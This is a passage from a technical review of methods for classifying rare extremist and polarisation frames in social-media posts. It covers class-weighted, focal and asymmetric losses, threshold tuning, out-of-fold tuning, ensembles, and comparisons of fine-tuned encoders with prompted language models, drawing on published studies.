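−[(n/N) log p + (1 − n/N) log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals n/N, the frame's share of the training data. An untrained model with p near 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 for every frame. The table gives the loss at the best constant p for four frames in the 940 texts of Nefriana and colleagues.

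| Frame | Positive examples | Best constant p | Loss at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation and demonisation | 239 | 0.254 | 0.57 |
| Victimisation | 104 | 0.111 | 0.35 |
| Religious | 51 | 0.054 | 0.21 |
| Imminent war or crisis | 18 | 0.019 | 0.09 |

For the imminent war frame, training can remove 86% of the initial loss by lowering every post's score to 0.019. These scores are far below a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier never flags the frame. The model learns to recognise these posts only by reducing the remaining loss of 0.09. For dehumanisation, the remaining loss is six times as large.

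In a shared network, most of the remaining loss comes from the common frames, so training adjusts the encoder mainly to the wording that distinguishes them. A separate classifier for imminent war avoids this problem, but it has only about 13 positive training examples to adjust hundreds of millions of parameters. A shared encoder can reuse what it has learned about naming an enemy from 204 us-versus-them posts. Researchers can also use weighted losses and lower thresholds to shift the balance toward the rare frames.

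There is some indirect evidence on how much sharing an encoder helps. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder to predict the level of radicalisation of English posts in COUNTER, the dataset that Riabi and colleagues relabelled. Adding a second task, such as predicting the post's ideology, raised macro-F1 from 0.564 to between 0.565 and 0.583. Each task has its own final layer, as frames would, but the radicalisation levels are steps on one scale and, unlike frames, cannot occur together.

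### Frames that occur together

Unlike the previous two designs, the label power-set directly uses the fact that certain frames tend to appear in the same post. It treats every combination of frames as a separate class, so eight frames allow up to 2⁸ = 256 classes. If eight of the 18 posts about imminent war also carried the us-versus-them frame, six also carried victimisation and four carried no other frame, the model would have to learn three classes from eight, six and four examples. It also could not predict a combination absent from the training data.

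A classifier chain splits the data less. It predicts the frames in a fixed order, and each classifier receives the text and the labels already predicted. If posts about imminent war usually portray the writer's group as a victim, a chain can use a victimisation label as a clue. But an early error can affect every later label. The chain may also overfit to the dependence between labels. If all 13 training posts about imminent war happened to have the victimisation label too, it could learn that a post without that label is never about imminent war.

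Frames can also co-occur because their codebook criteria overlap. In the eight-frame scheme, scripture counts towards both the religious and legitimacy frames, so a classifier chain that learned to predict one from the other would partly be learning this overlap.

When a generative model writes a list of labels, each label becomes part of the input for the next, much as in a classifier chain. A researcher can avoid this by asking about one frame at a time, but that multiplies the number of requests. Asking eight questions about each of the 310,532 Facebook posts in the study by Nefriana and colleagues would take about 2.5 million requests.

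### Data, cost and reproducibility

A fine-tuned encoder needs labelled examples and a graphics processor for training, but once trained it runs quickly and needs little computing power. It gives the same post the same score every time, and researchers can archive it so that others can check their results. Training involves some randomness, so de Kock and colleagues averaged their results over five runs.

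A fine-tuned generative model also needs labelled examples and is much larger. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as RoBERTa-large.

A prompted model needs no training examples, so a researcher with a finished codebook can start at once, but classifying each post takes money or computing time. To code each sentence, for example, Adam and colleagues sent the model the coding rules, eight examples and the whole newspaper article.

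Small changes to a prompt can change the labels considerably, as Melis and colleagues found with definitions of hate speech. The number of examples matters too. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B randomly chosen examples for recognising hyperpartisan (strongly one-sided) articles. Its F1 was 0.75 with one example per class, 0.62 with four and 0.59 with ten.

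Researchers usually set a prompted model to choose the most probable next word every time, which removes most of the random variation. But a company can update or withdraw a proprietary model, and after that nobody can repeat the labelling. Open models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

An encoder also makes it easier to trade precision against recall, because a researcher can move the threshold on its scores. Adam and colleagues had their prompted model output a confidence score with each answer and tried 21 thresholds, but none improved F1. The average confidence score was above 0.93, although the model was wrong on more than 20% of sentences.

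### Fine-tuning against prompting

Maggini and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, with ten datasets in five languages. The datasets cover hyperpartisan news, fake news, the political leaning of articles, and harmful tweets about Covid-19. Each text has only one label, so the benchmark does not test multi-label classification.

Maggini and colleagues compared encoders ranging from RoBERTa (2019) to ModernBERT (2024) with three small generative models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the generative models and also prompted them with general instructions, expert definitions, codebooks, step-by-step reasoning and up to ten examples per class. Fine-tuning did better than prompting in 28 of 33 cases. Fine-tuned encoders scored best on six datasets and fine-tuned generative models on four, mostly in fake news and political leaning, where knowledge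 of the world helps.

Prompted models trailed by different margins on different tasks. On political leaning, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.42 with instructions alone. On hyperpartisan articles, a model prompted with a codebook scored 0.81, compared with 0.865 for the best encoder.

Detecting harmful tweets is the task closest to detecting extremist frames, because its positive class is small. Maggini and colleagues report weighted F1, which makes the classifiers look better than they are because the large harmless class dominates the score. In the English test set, 16% of the tweets are harmful, so a program that never flags anything would score 0.77. RoBERTa-large scored 0.92. The best result from prompting was 0.83, and Llama-3.1-8B with an expert definition scored 0.76, no better than never flagging.

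Only 3% of the 325 tweets in the Bulgarian test set are harmful, so a model that never flagged a tweet would score about 0.955. Among the fine-tuned models, only the smaller ModernBERT was clearly better, at 0.966. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.51 with the general prompt and 0.68 with an expert definition. If Llama's scores use the same weighting as the others, it must have flagged about two-thirds of the harmless tweets with the general prompt and nearly half with the expert definition, unless many of its answers were in an unusable format, which Maggini and colleagues counted as errors.

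Adam and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting for detecting threat and solution frames, using 440 hand-coded articles from two Austrian newspapers. A sentence could carry both frames or neither. They fine-tuned gbert-large, a German encoder from 2020, and gave it each sentence together with the one before. They prompted Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, with detailed rules, four positive and four negative examples, and the full article. The encoder had an F1 of 0.83 on each frame, and the prompted model had 0.78. The two models gave different labels to more than 20% of the sentences, and the encoder was right about twice as often on those.

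However, the design favours the encoder. Adam and colleagues split the data by sentence, so sentences from one article could be in both the training and test sets. Each sentence also inherited the label of the longer passage that contained it. The sentence before a test sentence was therefore often a training example from the same passage with the same label, and the encoder could have scored well partly by memorising it. Without the preceding sentence as input, the encoder's F1 dropped to the low 0.70s, below the prompted model's. Some of that drop must come from losing useful context, but the experiment cannot show how much.

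Half of the test sentences for each frame contained that frame. For the threat frame, the encoder had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.80, while the prompted model had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.81. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 22% for the encoder and 18% for the prompted model. If only 2% of sentences contained the frame and the error rates stayed the same, both models would have a precision of about 0.08, and the encoder's lead in F1 would disappear.

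*Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025) compared open models with OpenAI's proprietary ones on 4,933 Indian posts. Each post was derogatory, exclusionary (shutting out a community, often through humour) or dangerous (could lead to violence). The table gives macro-F1 on 987 test posts. All the models are from 2024.

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
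| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | not tested |

Random guessing would score about 0.33 on this test, so the three smallest models gained almost nothing from the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous speech from 0.14 to 0.81, compared with 0.49 for the prompted GPT-4o. It also reduced the lead of the proprietary models to two points. After fine-tuning, a Llama model 70 times as large scored at most four points higher, and combining the four Llama models added less than one point because they made similar errors. This suggests that the labels and the amount of data limited the scores more than the choice of model did.

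This test included no harmless posts, so it measures how well a model sorts extreme speech into types. A researcher would still have to find that speech first. Mahajan and Rangaswamy also took their scores for older encoders, about 0.57, from the paper that introduced the dataset, which used a version with duplicates. The table therefore does not show how a well-trained encoder would do on the same posts.

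All three comparisons favour fine-tuning, but none covers a frame as rare as imminent war. Adam and colleagues had 2,575 threat sentences, and Mahajan and Rangaswamy had at least 814 training posts per class. The smallest positive class, harmful Bulgarian tweets, had about 90 training examples, and there fine-tuning barely beat a program that never flags anything. For a frame with 13 examples, a good prompt might well do better than fine-tuning.

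### Further pretraining on extremist text

Researchers can also pretrain an encoder further on extremist posts before fine-tuning it. De Kock and colleagues collected all 19.4 million posts publicly available up to November 2024 on Stormfront and on Incels, a misogynist forum. They used about 9 million posts from each to continue pretraining XLM-T, a multilingual encoder already adapted to Twitter. This training needs no labelled posts because the model learns by predicting hidden words. They then fine-tuned the model on COUNTER's English posts.

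| Pretraining text added | Radicalisation level | Call for action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.646 |
| Incels | 0.596 | 0.681 |
| Stormfront | 0.596 | 0.638 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.667 |

With a second task added, the best scores were 0.621 for radicalisation level and 0.690 for call for action. Each is the highest of 16 combinations, so they probably overstate the gain slightly. French posts benefited less, as one would expect given that the forums were mostly in English.

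The posts in COUNTER are mainly jihadist and far-right, yet text from a misogynist forum helped at least as much as text from Stormfront. De Kock and colleagues suggest that extremist movements may share some ways of writing, but the encoder may instead have benefited from any additional informal English. Testing this would require a version trained on the same number of ordinary forum posts, which they did not include.

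On a separate hate speech dataset, Stormfront text improved the detection of hate against immigrants, and Incels text improved the detection of misogyny. This supports the idea that the content of the text matters. The method is useful for rare frames because it needs no additional positive examples, but it requires a large collection of text from a similar community.

### Tests of newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the leading companies' newest models on extremist frames. The closest work uses models up to a year and a half old, on related tasks.

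Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, to label 305,217 comments with a narrative frame. They chose the model after comparing commercial and open models with human coders. But the six frames (political, security and military, religious and cultural, historical grievance, humanitarian, and economic) are ordinary ways of discussing a conflict, and none concerns dehumanisation or the justification of violence.

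When Khare and colleagues asked the same model to separate opinions from questions, satire and factual claims, it found only one of the 14 factual claims, a rare category. They also compared it with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on deciding whether 200 posts were relevant to the conflict, and the models differed by only two correct labels.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models apply the definition they receive. The study gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models one criterion at a time: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, or usable instructions for causing harm.

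On news-site comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of the texts that violated the wording criterion but labelled only 63% of all texts correctly, because it also flagged mild, joking or quoted language. On the intent criterion, it found only 33% of violations. When a text violated just one of the intent and instructions criteria, it labelled both criteria correctly in 17 to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset. The older Llama 3.1 70B also made errors on the instructions criterion, for example by flagging a question about getting away with murder that contained no instructions.

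Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score each text on six features, then applied fixed rules to turn those scores into reference labels. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority judgment of five people matched the reference labels 82 to 98% of the time, depending on the criterion. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference labels.

### Why prompted models over-report

A prompted model may classify posts by their general harmfulness even when the prompt specifies a narrower category. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this with the German law against incitement to hatred. The law requires an attack on a protected group that is suited to disturbing the public peace, so many offensive posts are legal. The test used six models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5 mini from 2025, and 868 posts on which two annotators had agreed.

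The comparison covered three methods. The short prompt only named the law and asked for a yes or no. The long prompt added definitions of each legal element and told the model to reason through them. The third method, Rulemapping, asked about each element separately. A fixed program then combined the answers and counted a post as illegal only if every required element was present. The table gives precision and recall.

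| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Separate elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

Judging by the published figures, about 80 of the 868 posts were illegal. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20% of the legal posts with the long prompt, but under 2% when it judged each element separately. If 2% of posts were illegal, that would raise precision from about 0.09 to about 0.5. But a single wrong "no" on a required element makes the whole answer "no", which is probably why GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts.

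Von Cossel suggests that models flag too many posts because they learned from texts in which toxic content is far more common than illegal content. In one German dataset, toxic labels outnumber illegal ones by about nine to one. With the ordinary prompts, most models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes merely for mentioning it, although a different part of the law covers denial.

Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind Rulemapping. The expert-labelled test contained only nine illegal posts, and precision on it was lower (0.62 for GPT-4o), though still well above the long prompt's 0.29. Building and refining the questions took seven to eight hours.

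A researcher could split a frame into questions in the same way. For violence as a religious duty, the questions might be whether the post refers to violence against people, whether the writer approves of it, and whether the writer gives a religious reason. A post would need a yes to all three, so one that quotes scripture without approving of violence should not qualify. Nobody seems to have tested this on extremist frames.

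Not knowing the base rate is another likely reason that prompted models flag too many posts for rare frames. Fine-tuning with binary cross-entropy lowers the scores for a rare frame towards its share of the training data, which leads to missed posts. Prompted models get no such adjustment, and codebooks seldom mention how rare a frame is.

The context in a prompt can also increase false positives. Adam and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick labelled neutral sentences as solution framing when the surrounding article discussed climate solutions. De Kock and colleagues asked seven open models whether particular words were in-group language on Stormfront or Incels. Giving the models posts that contained the word raised recall but lowered precision, perhaps because the prompt stated that the posts came from an extremist forum. An analyst who tells a model that a post comes from an extremist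 group could also get more false positives.

Over-reporting varies by language and topic. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that both Claude and a Llama-based model flagged too many Greek texts as hateful and had higher precision in English and French. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, classifiers trained on a language model's labels made four to five times as many false positives about border control as the topic's share of the test set would predict, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. These ratios are uncertain because there were only about 11 such comments.

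A prompt can also make a model under-report. In *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Kadasi, Tiwari and Singh (2026) tested 12 prompts on Gemma 3 27B and chose one that asked for explicit, unambiguous evidence. The model did fairly well at deciding whether a post was polarised, with an average macro-F1 of 0.762, but averaged only 0.444 at identifying six manifestations of polarisation. It missed many indirect posts, including a sarcastic English one telling people to stop whining about the cost of supporting Ukraine.

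### Refusals and missing vocabulary

Developers train most generative models to refuse some harmful requests, and a labelling task can trigger a refusal. De Kock and colleagues saw this in a small number of cases when they asked Llama 3.3 70B to define extremist terms, mainly when the prompt did not explain that the work was for research. Refusals are a particular problem for rare frames because the most hateful posts are probably the most likely to cause them. If a program records each refusal as "frame absent", the classifier will miss the posts an analyst most wants to find. It is safer to count refusals separately and send those posts to a person.

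Safety training might also make a model more likely to label a borderline post as harmful, but none of these studies isolates the effect. Doing so would require testing the same model on the same posts before and after safety training.

Developers also commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, which may leave a model with less knowledge of extremist language, but the filtering is far from complete. *Beyond the pale* estimates that Dolma, the open text collection used to train the OLMo models, probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content and hate speech, some of them direct calls for violence.

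Models lack some of the vocabulary used on extremist forums. Llama 3.3 could not correctly explain "KLASP", an acronym for a Ku Klux Klan motto. Its explanations of Incels terms were correct 45% of the time when the prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90% of the time with full instructions and ten posts that used the term. On Stormfront, where writers rely more on acronyms and symbols, only 74% were correct with ten posts. A prompt for labelling posts from such a forum should therefore include a glossary, updated as the slang changes.

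## Training when a frame has few positive examples

Suppose 2 of 100 training posts contain a frame. Under binary cross-entropy, the usual loss, each post pushes the model's score for the frame by y − p, where y is the label (1 or 0) and p is the model's current probability that the post contains the frame. An untrained model gives every post a p of about 0.5. The 98 negative posts therefore push the score down by a total of 98 × 0.5 = 49, and the two positive posts push it up by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so 98% of the training signal comes from negative posts.

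The scores fall until the upward push from positive examples balances the downward push from negative ones, at a p of about 0.02, the frame's share of the posts. The model still has to find the wording that distinguishes two posts from the other 98, and those two also differ from the rest in many irrelevant ways, such as a place name or a spelling mistake. Training also uses small batches. With 16 posts per batch, about 72% of batches (0.98¹⁶) contain no positive example and only push the scores down.

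A large model can easily memorise a few positive examples. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) showed this with BERT on named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and so on. After the researchers removed most of the training sentences that contained place names, BERT still labelled its training data about as well as before but did much worse on new sentences.

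### Weighting the positives

The most common remedy multiplies the loss of each positive post by a weight w:

loss = −[w y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with w = negatives / positives

In the example, w is 98 / 2 = 49. The two positives now push the scores up with a total force of 49 × 1 = 49, which matches the downward force of the negatives, so the scores no longer sink towards 0.02.

Giving positive examples w times the weight of negative ones in training makes the model's scores too high to read as probabilities. If a post has a true chance q of carrying the frame, a well-fitted weighted model gives it a score of wq / (wq + 1 − q). With w = 49, a post with a 20% chance scores 0.92, and one with a 2% chance scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then flags every post with more than a 2% chance, which produces many false alarms.

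The best threshold for F1 is usually much higher than 2%. F1 equals 2 × true positives / (flagged posts + positive posts). Flagging one more post that has probability q of being positive adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. If the best F1 a classifier can reach is 0.4, it should flag posts with a probability above 20%. Giving positive examples a weight of 4 in training produces this cutoff when the classifier flags scores above 0.5, so a weight of 49 is far too heavy for maximizing F1.

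In practice, weighted models often flag too few posts, probably because they memorise the positive posts in the training data. Once a model has memorised a post, its loss on that post is so close to zero that multiplying it by 49 has little effect.

In *Aaron at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Anampiu (2026) applied class weights when training a model to label the competition's English posts by type of polarisation (political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or other). The weights ranged from 1.73 for political posts to 41.95 for gender or sexual ones. Macro-F1 on validation posts rose from 0.412 without weights to 0.472 with them. Anampiu reports gains of 10 to 15 points on rare labels and little change on frequent ones. The model still rarely predicted the gender or sexual label, which 2.2% of posts carry, and its F1 on that label was 0.32.

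The weights may not have produced the whole gain. The paper gives the same figure, 5.98 points, for the largest gain from threshold tuning, so it may have counted one improvement for both methods.

Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, tested class weights on classifying English posts as polarised or not. Removing the weights lowered macro-F1 from 0.803 to 0.721. Oguntade attributes the drop to the model predicting only the majority class, but a model that did so would score about 0.39. About 36% of the posts were polarised, so the result is weak evidence about rare labels.

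The clearest failure was on a much larger dataset. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder, on 170,623 descriptions of attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, where an attack can have more than one of nine types. Meher weighted each type by its inverse frequency, so hijackings, with 613 training examples, got a weight of 278. On later attacks, with the threshold at 0.5, the model found only 40 of 154 hijackings, for an F1 of 0.37. Its F1 was 0.24 on hostage-taking behind barricades and 0.31 on unarmed assault.

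Meher concludes that these types have too little data. But ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on texts about armed conflict, scored 0.70, 0.49 and 0.66 on the same three types, so the training examples were enough for a model already trained on the vocabulary. Without an unweighted run, it is unclear whether the weights helped.

### Focal and asymmetric loss

Class weights treat all negatives alike, whereas focal loss reduces the loss of posts the model already classifies well. Researchers in computer vision developed it for finding objects in images, where most of the picture is background. For one post and one frame, it is

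loss = −[y (1 − p)^g log p + (1 − y) p^g log(1 − p)]

where g is usually 2. With g = 0 it is ordinary binary cross-entropy.

Asymmetric loss uses different exponents for positives and negatives, a and b. It also subtracts a margin m from the score of each negative, so that very easy negatives count for nothing:

loss = −[y (1 − p)^a log p + (1 − y) s^b log(1 − s)], with s = max(p − m, 0)

The table compares the three losses on four invented posts, using the common settings a = 0, b = 4 and m = 0.05.

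| Post | p | Binary cross-entropy | Focal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy negative, such as a birthday greeting | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.000008 | 0 |
| Hard negative, such as an angry post without the frame | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Positive that the model misses | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 2.30 |
| Positive that the model finds | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

With binary cross-entropy, 98 easy negatives have a combined loss of about 2.0, nearly as much as one missed positive. Focal loss reduces that total to less than 0.001.

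When positives are scarce, focal loss gives almost no weight to those the model has started to recognise, although there are few to learn from. It also concentrates training on hard posts, many of which are hard because annotators mislabelled them. Asymmetric loss keeps the full signal from positives but reduces the loss on the hard negative in the table to 8% of its ordinary value. A model trained this way may learn to tolerate false alarms on angry posts, which a frame classifier has to distinguish from positives. Asymmetric loss also has three settings, which a researcher would have to choose using a handful of validation positives.

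Guo and Chang (2026), in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, compared binary cross-entropy with focal and weighted loss for classifying kinds of polarisation. The table gives macro-F1 on development data for the five languages they report.

| Language | Binary cross-entropy | Focal | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Hindi | 0.772 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| Telugu | 0.225 | 0.299 | 0.437 |
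| Amharic | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.459 |
| Hausa | 0.112 | 0.272 | 0.251 |

Weighted loss raised scores by an average of 10 points in these five languages but by only 3.5 points across all 22, from 0.492 to 0.527, so the five languages overstate its average benefit. Guo and Chang call focal loss unstable when labels are sparse. The Telugu result fits that description, but focal loss did best in Hausa, which had the lowest score without treatment.

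The evidence for asymmetric loss is weaker. Le and Phung (2026), in *AlphaLyrae at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, used it on Chinese posts and reached a macro-F1 of 0.667 on the six manifestations of polarisation, compared with 0.461 for the organisers' baseline. But they also started from a different encoder, which they had first trained to detect polarisation, so the 21-point difference can't be attributed to the loss.

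### Repeating or removing posts

Oversampling shows the model each positive post several times. Repeating both positives in the example 49 times gives 98 positives and 98 negatives, and the total loss is the same as with a weight of 49. With oversampling, though, most batches contain a positive example, which makes training steadier.

Repeating the positive posts adds no new wording, so the model can memorise them just as easily. If a researcher makes the copies before splitting the data, the same post can end up in both the training and test sets, and the test score is then not a reliable measure of how well the model classifies new posts.

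Copying posts causes a further problem in multi-label data, because each copy carries all of the post's labels. Suppose eight of the 18 posts about imminent war in the eight-frame dataset also carry the us-versus-them frame. Using each of the 18 posts ten times would add 72 copies to the 204 us-versus-them posts, and the classifier might learn to associate that frame with war.

Undersampling removes negatives instead. To balance the example, a researcher would have to discard 96 of the 98 negative posts, and with them most of the information about what ordinary posts look like. Dahl, Völckers and Mierzwa (2026), in *Tralaleros at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, found that undersampling harmed performance on yes-or-no detection, where the classes are much more balanced than for a rare frame.

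### A separate threshold for each frame

A researcher can also lower the threshold for a rare frame without changing the model. Suppose a classifier has scored ten validation posts, three of which carry the frame. For each post, the last column gives the F1 if the threshold equals that post's score, so that the classifier flags the post and all those with higher scores.

| Post | Score | Carries the frame? | F1 with the threshold here |
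|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.44 | no | 0.40 |
| C | 0.36 | yes | 0.67 |
| D | 0.33 | yes | 0.86 |
| E | 0.21 | no | 0.75 |
| F | 0.18 | no | 0.67 |
| G | 0.12 | no | 0.60 |
| H | 0.09 | no | 0.55 |
| I | 0.05 | no | 0.50 |
| J | 0.02 | no | 0.46 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only post A, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.30, it flags A, B, C and D, which lowers precision to 3/4 but raises recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86.

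Now suppose the same classifier scores ten new posts. The three that carry the frame score 0.58, 0.27 and 0.24. Two of the others score 0.39 and 0.31, and the remaining five score below 0.20. At the tuned threshold of 0.30, the classifier flags one positive and two negatives, and F1 is 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 would have been 0.50, so tuning made the classifier worse on these posts.

The threshold of 0.30 was best for the first ten posts mostly because of post D. If D had scored 0.19, the best threshold would have been 0.19. With three positives, a search for the best threshold largely fits chance variation in the scores of individual posts. The resulting F1 overstates performance because it is the highest of the many values compared in the search.

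Oguntade's results on the English and Swahili posts of SemEval-2026 Task 9 show both the gain and the overfitting. In the English set, political posts outnumbered gender or sexual ones by about 16 to 1. Oguntade trained with class weights and then searched for thresholds in two stages, first trying values from 0.20 to 0.80 for all labels together, then adjusting each label's threshold by up to 0.15 in steps of 0.01. The table gives validation macro-F1 on the kinds of polarisation.

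| Language and model | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| English, DistilBERT | 0.245 | 0.464 |
| English, AfriBERTa | 0.330 | 0.437 |
| Swahili, AfriBERTa | 0.132 | 0.556 |
| Swahili, SwahBERT | 0.210 | 0.325 |

The paper's text gives different figures for some of these, including 0.53 for the tuned SwahBERT. On the official test, the English score was 0.341, slightly below the 0.347 of the organisers' baseline, which had no such treatment. The Swahili score was 0.498, compared with a baseline of 0.402. Oguntade attributes a drop of 10 to 15 points between validation and test to overfitted thresholds. The English data contained only 72 gender or sexual posts, so a validation set holding a fifth of the data had about 14 with which to choose among some 30 thresholds.

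Anampiu searched in coarser steps of 0.05 and lost only one point between validation and test on the English kinds of polarisation, but over four points on the English manifestations. Guo and Chang used 0.5 for every label because separate thresholds lowered the scores. *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a more cautious search for yes-or-no detection, which chooses one threshold per language from only nine candidates between 0.3 and 0.7. That range may not go low enough for a rare frame, because an unweighted classifier whose best F1 is 0.4 needs a threshold near 0.2.

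Tuning the threshold can only help if the scores rank posts with the frame above most others. Meher suggests that a better threshold could recover some of the missed hijackings, citing an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. But the model's yes-or-no decisions alone also give 0.63, the average of the recall (0.26) and the share of other attacks left unflagged (0.999). The AUC was therefore probably computed from those decisions instead of the scores, in which case it doesn't show how well a different threshold would work.

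### Out-of-fold tuning

Out-of-fold tuning reduces overfitting by using every labelled positive to choose the threshold, without scoring any post with a model that trained on it. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training posts into five parts, called folds, with a similar share of each frame in every fold.
2. Train a model on four folds and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has been the one left out, which takes five models.
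4. Pool the scores and choose the threshold for each frame on the whole pool.
5. Train a final model on all the training posts and apply those thresholds to it.

Pooling would give 72 positives for choosing a threshold for Oguntade's rarest English label, instead of about 14. For imminent war, Nefriana and colleagues had about 13 positives for training and three for validation, so pooling would give about 16. That is still few, but a single odd post would affect the threshold less.

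The extra training time is modest for an encoder. Oguntade's models took 20 to 45 minutes each to train on one graphics processor, so five would take under four hours. The final model trains on more data than each of the five fold models, so its scores may be slightly higher or lower and the thresholds won't fit it perfectly. Posts by one author should stay in the same fold, or the models will be scored on authors whose style they have already seen. The pooled F1 at the chosen thresholds is still too optimistic and can't replace a separate test.

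Team SMASH used this method in SemEval-2026 Task 9 and came first on manifestations in 9 of 18 languages. According to Naseem and colleagues, the organisers, SMASH trained models on five folds with three random starting points for each language. It averaged the raw scores and used the out-of-fold results to choose the thresholds and the weight of each model in the ensemble. In those nine languages, SMASH scored 2 to 10 points above the organisers' baseline, about 6 on average. No published comparison separates the effect of the thresholds from that of the ensemble.

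### Averaging several models

With few positives, the outcome of training depends heavily on chance, such as the order of the posts. Averaging several models cancels out some of this randomness. If each model's score has a random error with variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation r, the average of m models has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r) / m)

Averaging five models reduces the variance from v to 0.6v if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but only to 0.92v if the correlation is 0.9. Averaging therefore helps little when the models make the same mistakes.

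Averaging can also make an ensemble miss a frame that only one model has learned. If three models score a post 0.90, 0.02 and 0.02, the average is 0.31, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold after averaging.

Guo and Chang published test scores for their separate models and for their ensemble, which gave XLM-RoBERTa-large a weight of 0.7 and mDeBERTa a weight of 0.3. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over languages. The last row gives the scores of a single XLM-RoBERTa trained on all three tasks at once.

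| System | Polarised or not | Kind of polarisation | Manifestations |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa alone | 0.788 | 0.565 | 0.485 |
| mDeBERTa alone | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.456 |
| Ensemble of both | 0.796 | 0.575 | 0.484 |
| One model for all three tasks | 0.792 | 0.554 | 0.476 |

The ensemble gained one point or less on the first two tasks and nothing on manifestations. Dahl and colleagues also found only marginal gains when they used ensembles for yes-or-no detection.

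Choosing a suitable encoder can help as much as using an ensemble. SMASH combined several multilingual and single-language encoders and scored 0.584 on the Swahili manifestations. Anampiu scored 0.583 with a single encoder adapted to African languages, plus class weights and tuned thresholds. Anampiu reports a 36-point gain over the organisers' baseline, giving that baseline as 0.22, but the organisers report it as 0.565.

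NYCU-NLP, the other leading team on manifestations, came first in seven languages with generative models. Lin, Chu and Lee (2026), in *NYCU-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, combined Phi-4, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3, which have 14 to 27 billion parameters, by stacking, in which a small additional model learns how much weight to give each large one. It should learn these weights from out-of-fold scores, because otherwise it will give too much weight to whichever large model best memorised the training posts. The average macro-F1 on manifestations was 0.511, less than three points above that of Guo and Chang's much smaller encoders.

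### Borrowing from related datasets

A researcher who needs more examples of dehumanisation could add another team's dataset to their own. The usual approach is to train one encoder on both. For each post, the loss should include only the frames that the post's annotators looked for. A dataset that covers only dehumanisation has no labels for imminent war, for example, and treating the missing labels as "absent" would teach the model to miss posts that use that frame.

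Of the 24 papers in Bäumler and colleagues' survey that propose models, five describe a model trained on several tasks together. In one, the researchers added sarcasm detection, emotion detection and tasks with automatically generated labels to compensate for sparse data.

The main danger of borrowing positive examples from another dataset is that the other team may have defined the frame differently. If a researcher adds 200 borrowed positives to 13 of their own, 94% of the positive examples follow the other team's codebook. Codebooks for dehumanisation differ considerably, so the classifier could end up detecting something other than the frame the researcher defined. It may also learn to recognise which dataset a post came from if the frame is much more common in one of them.

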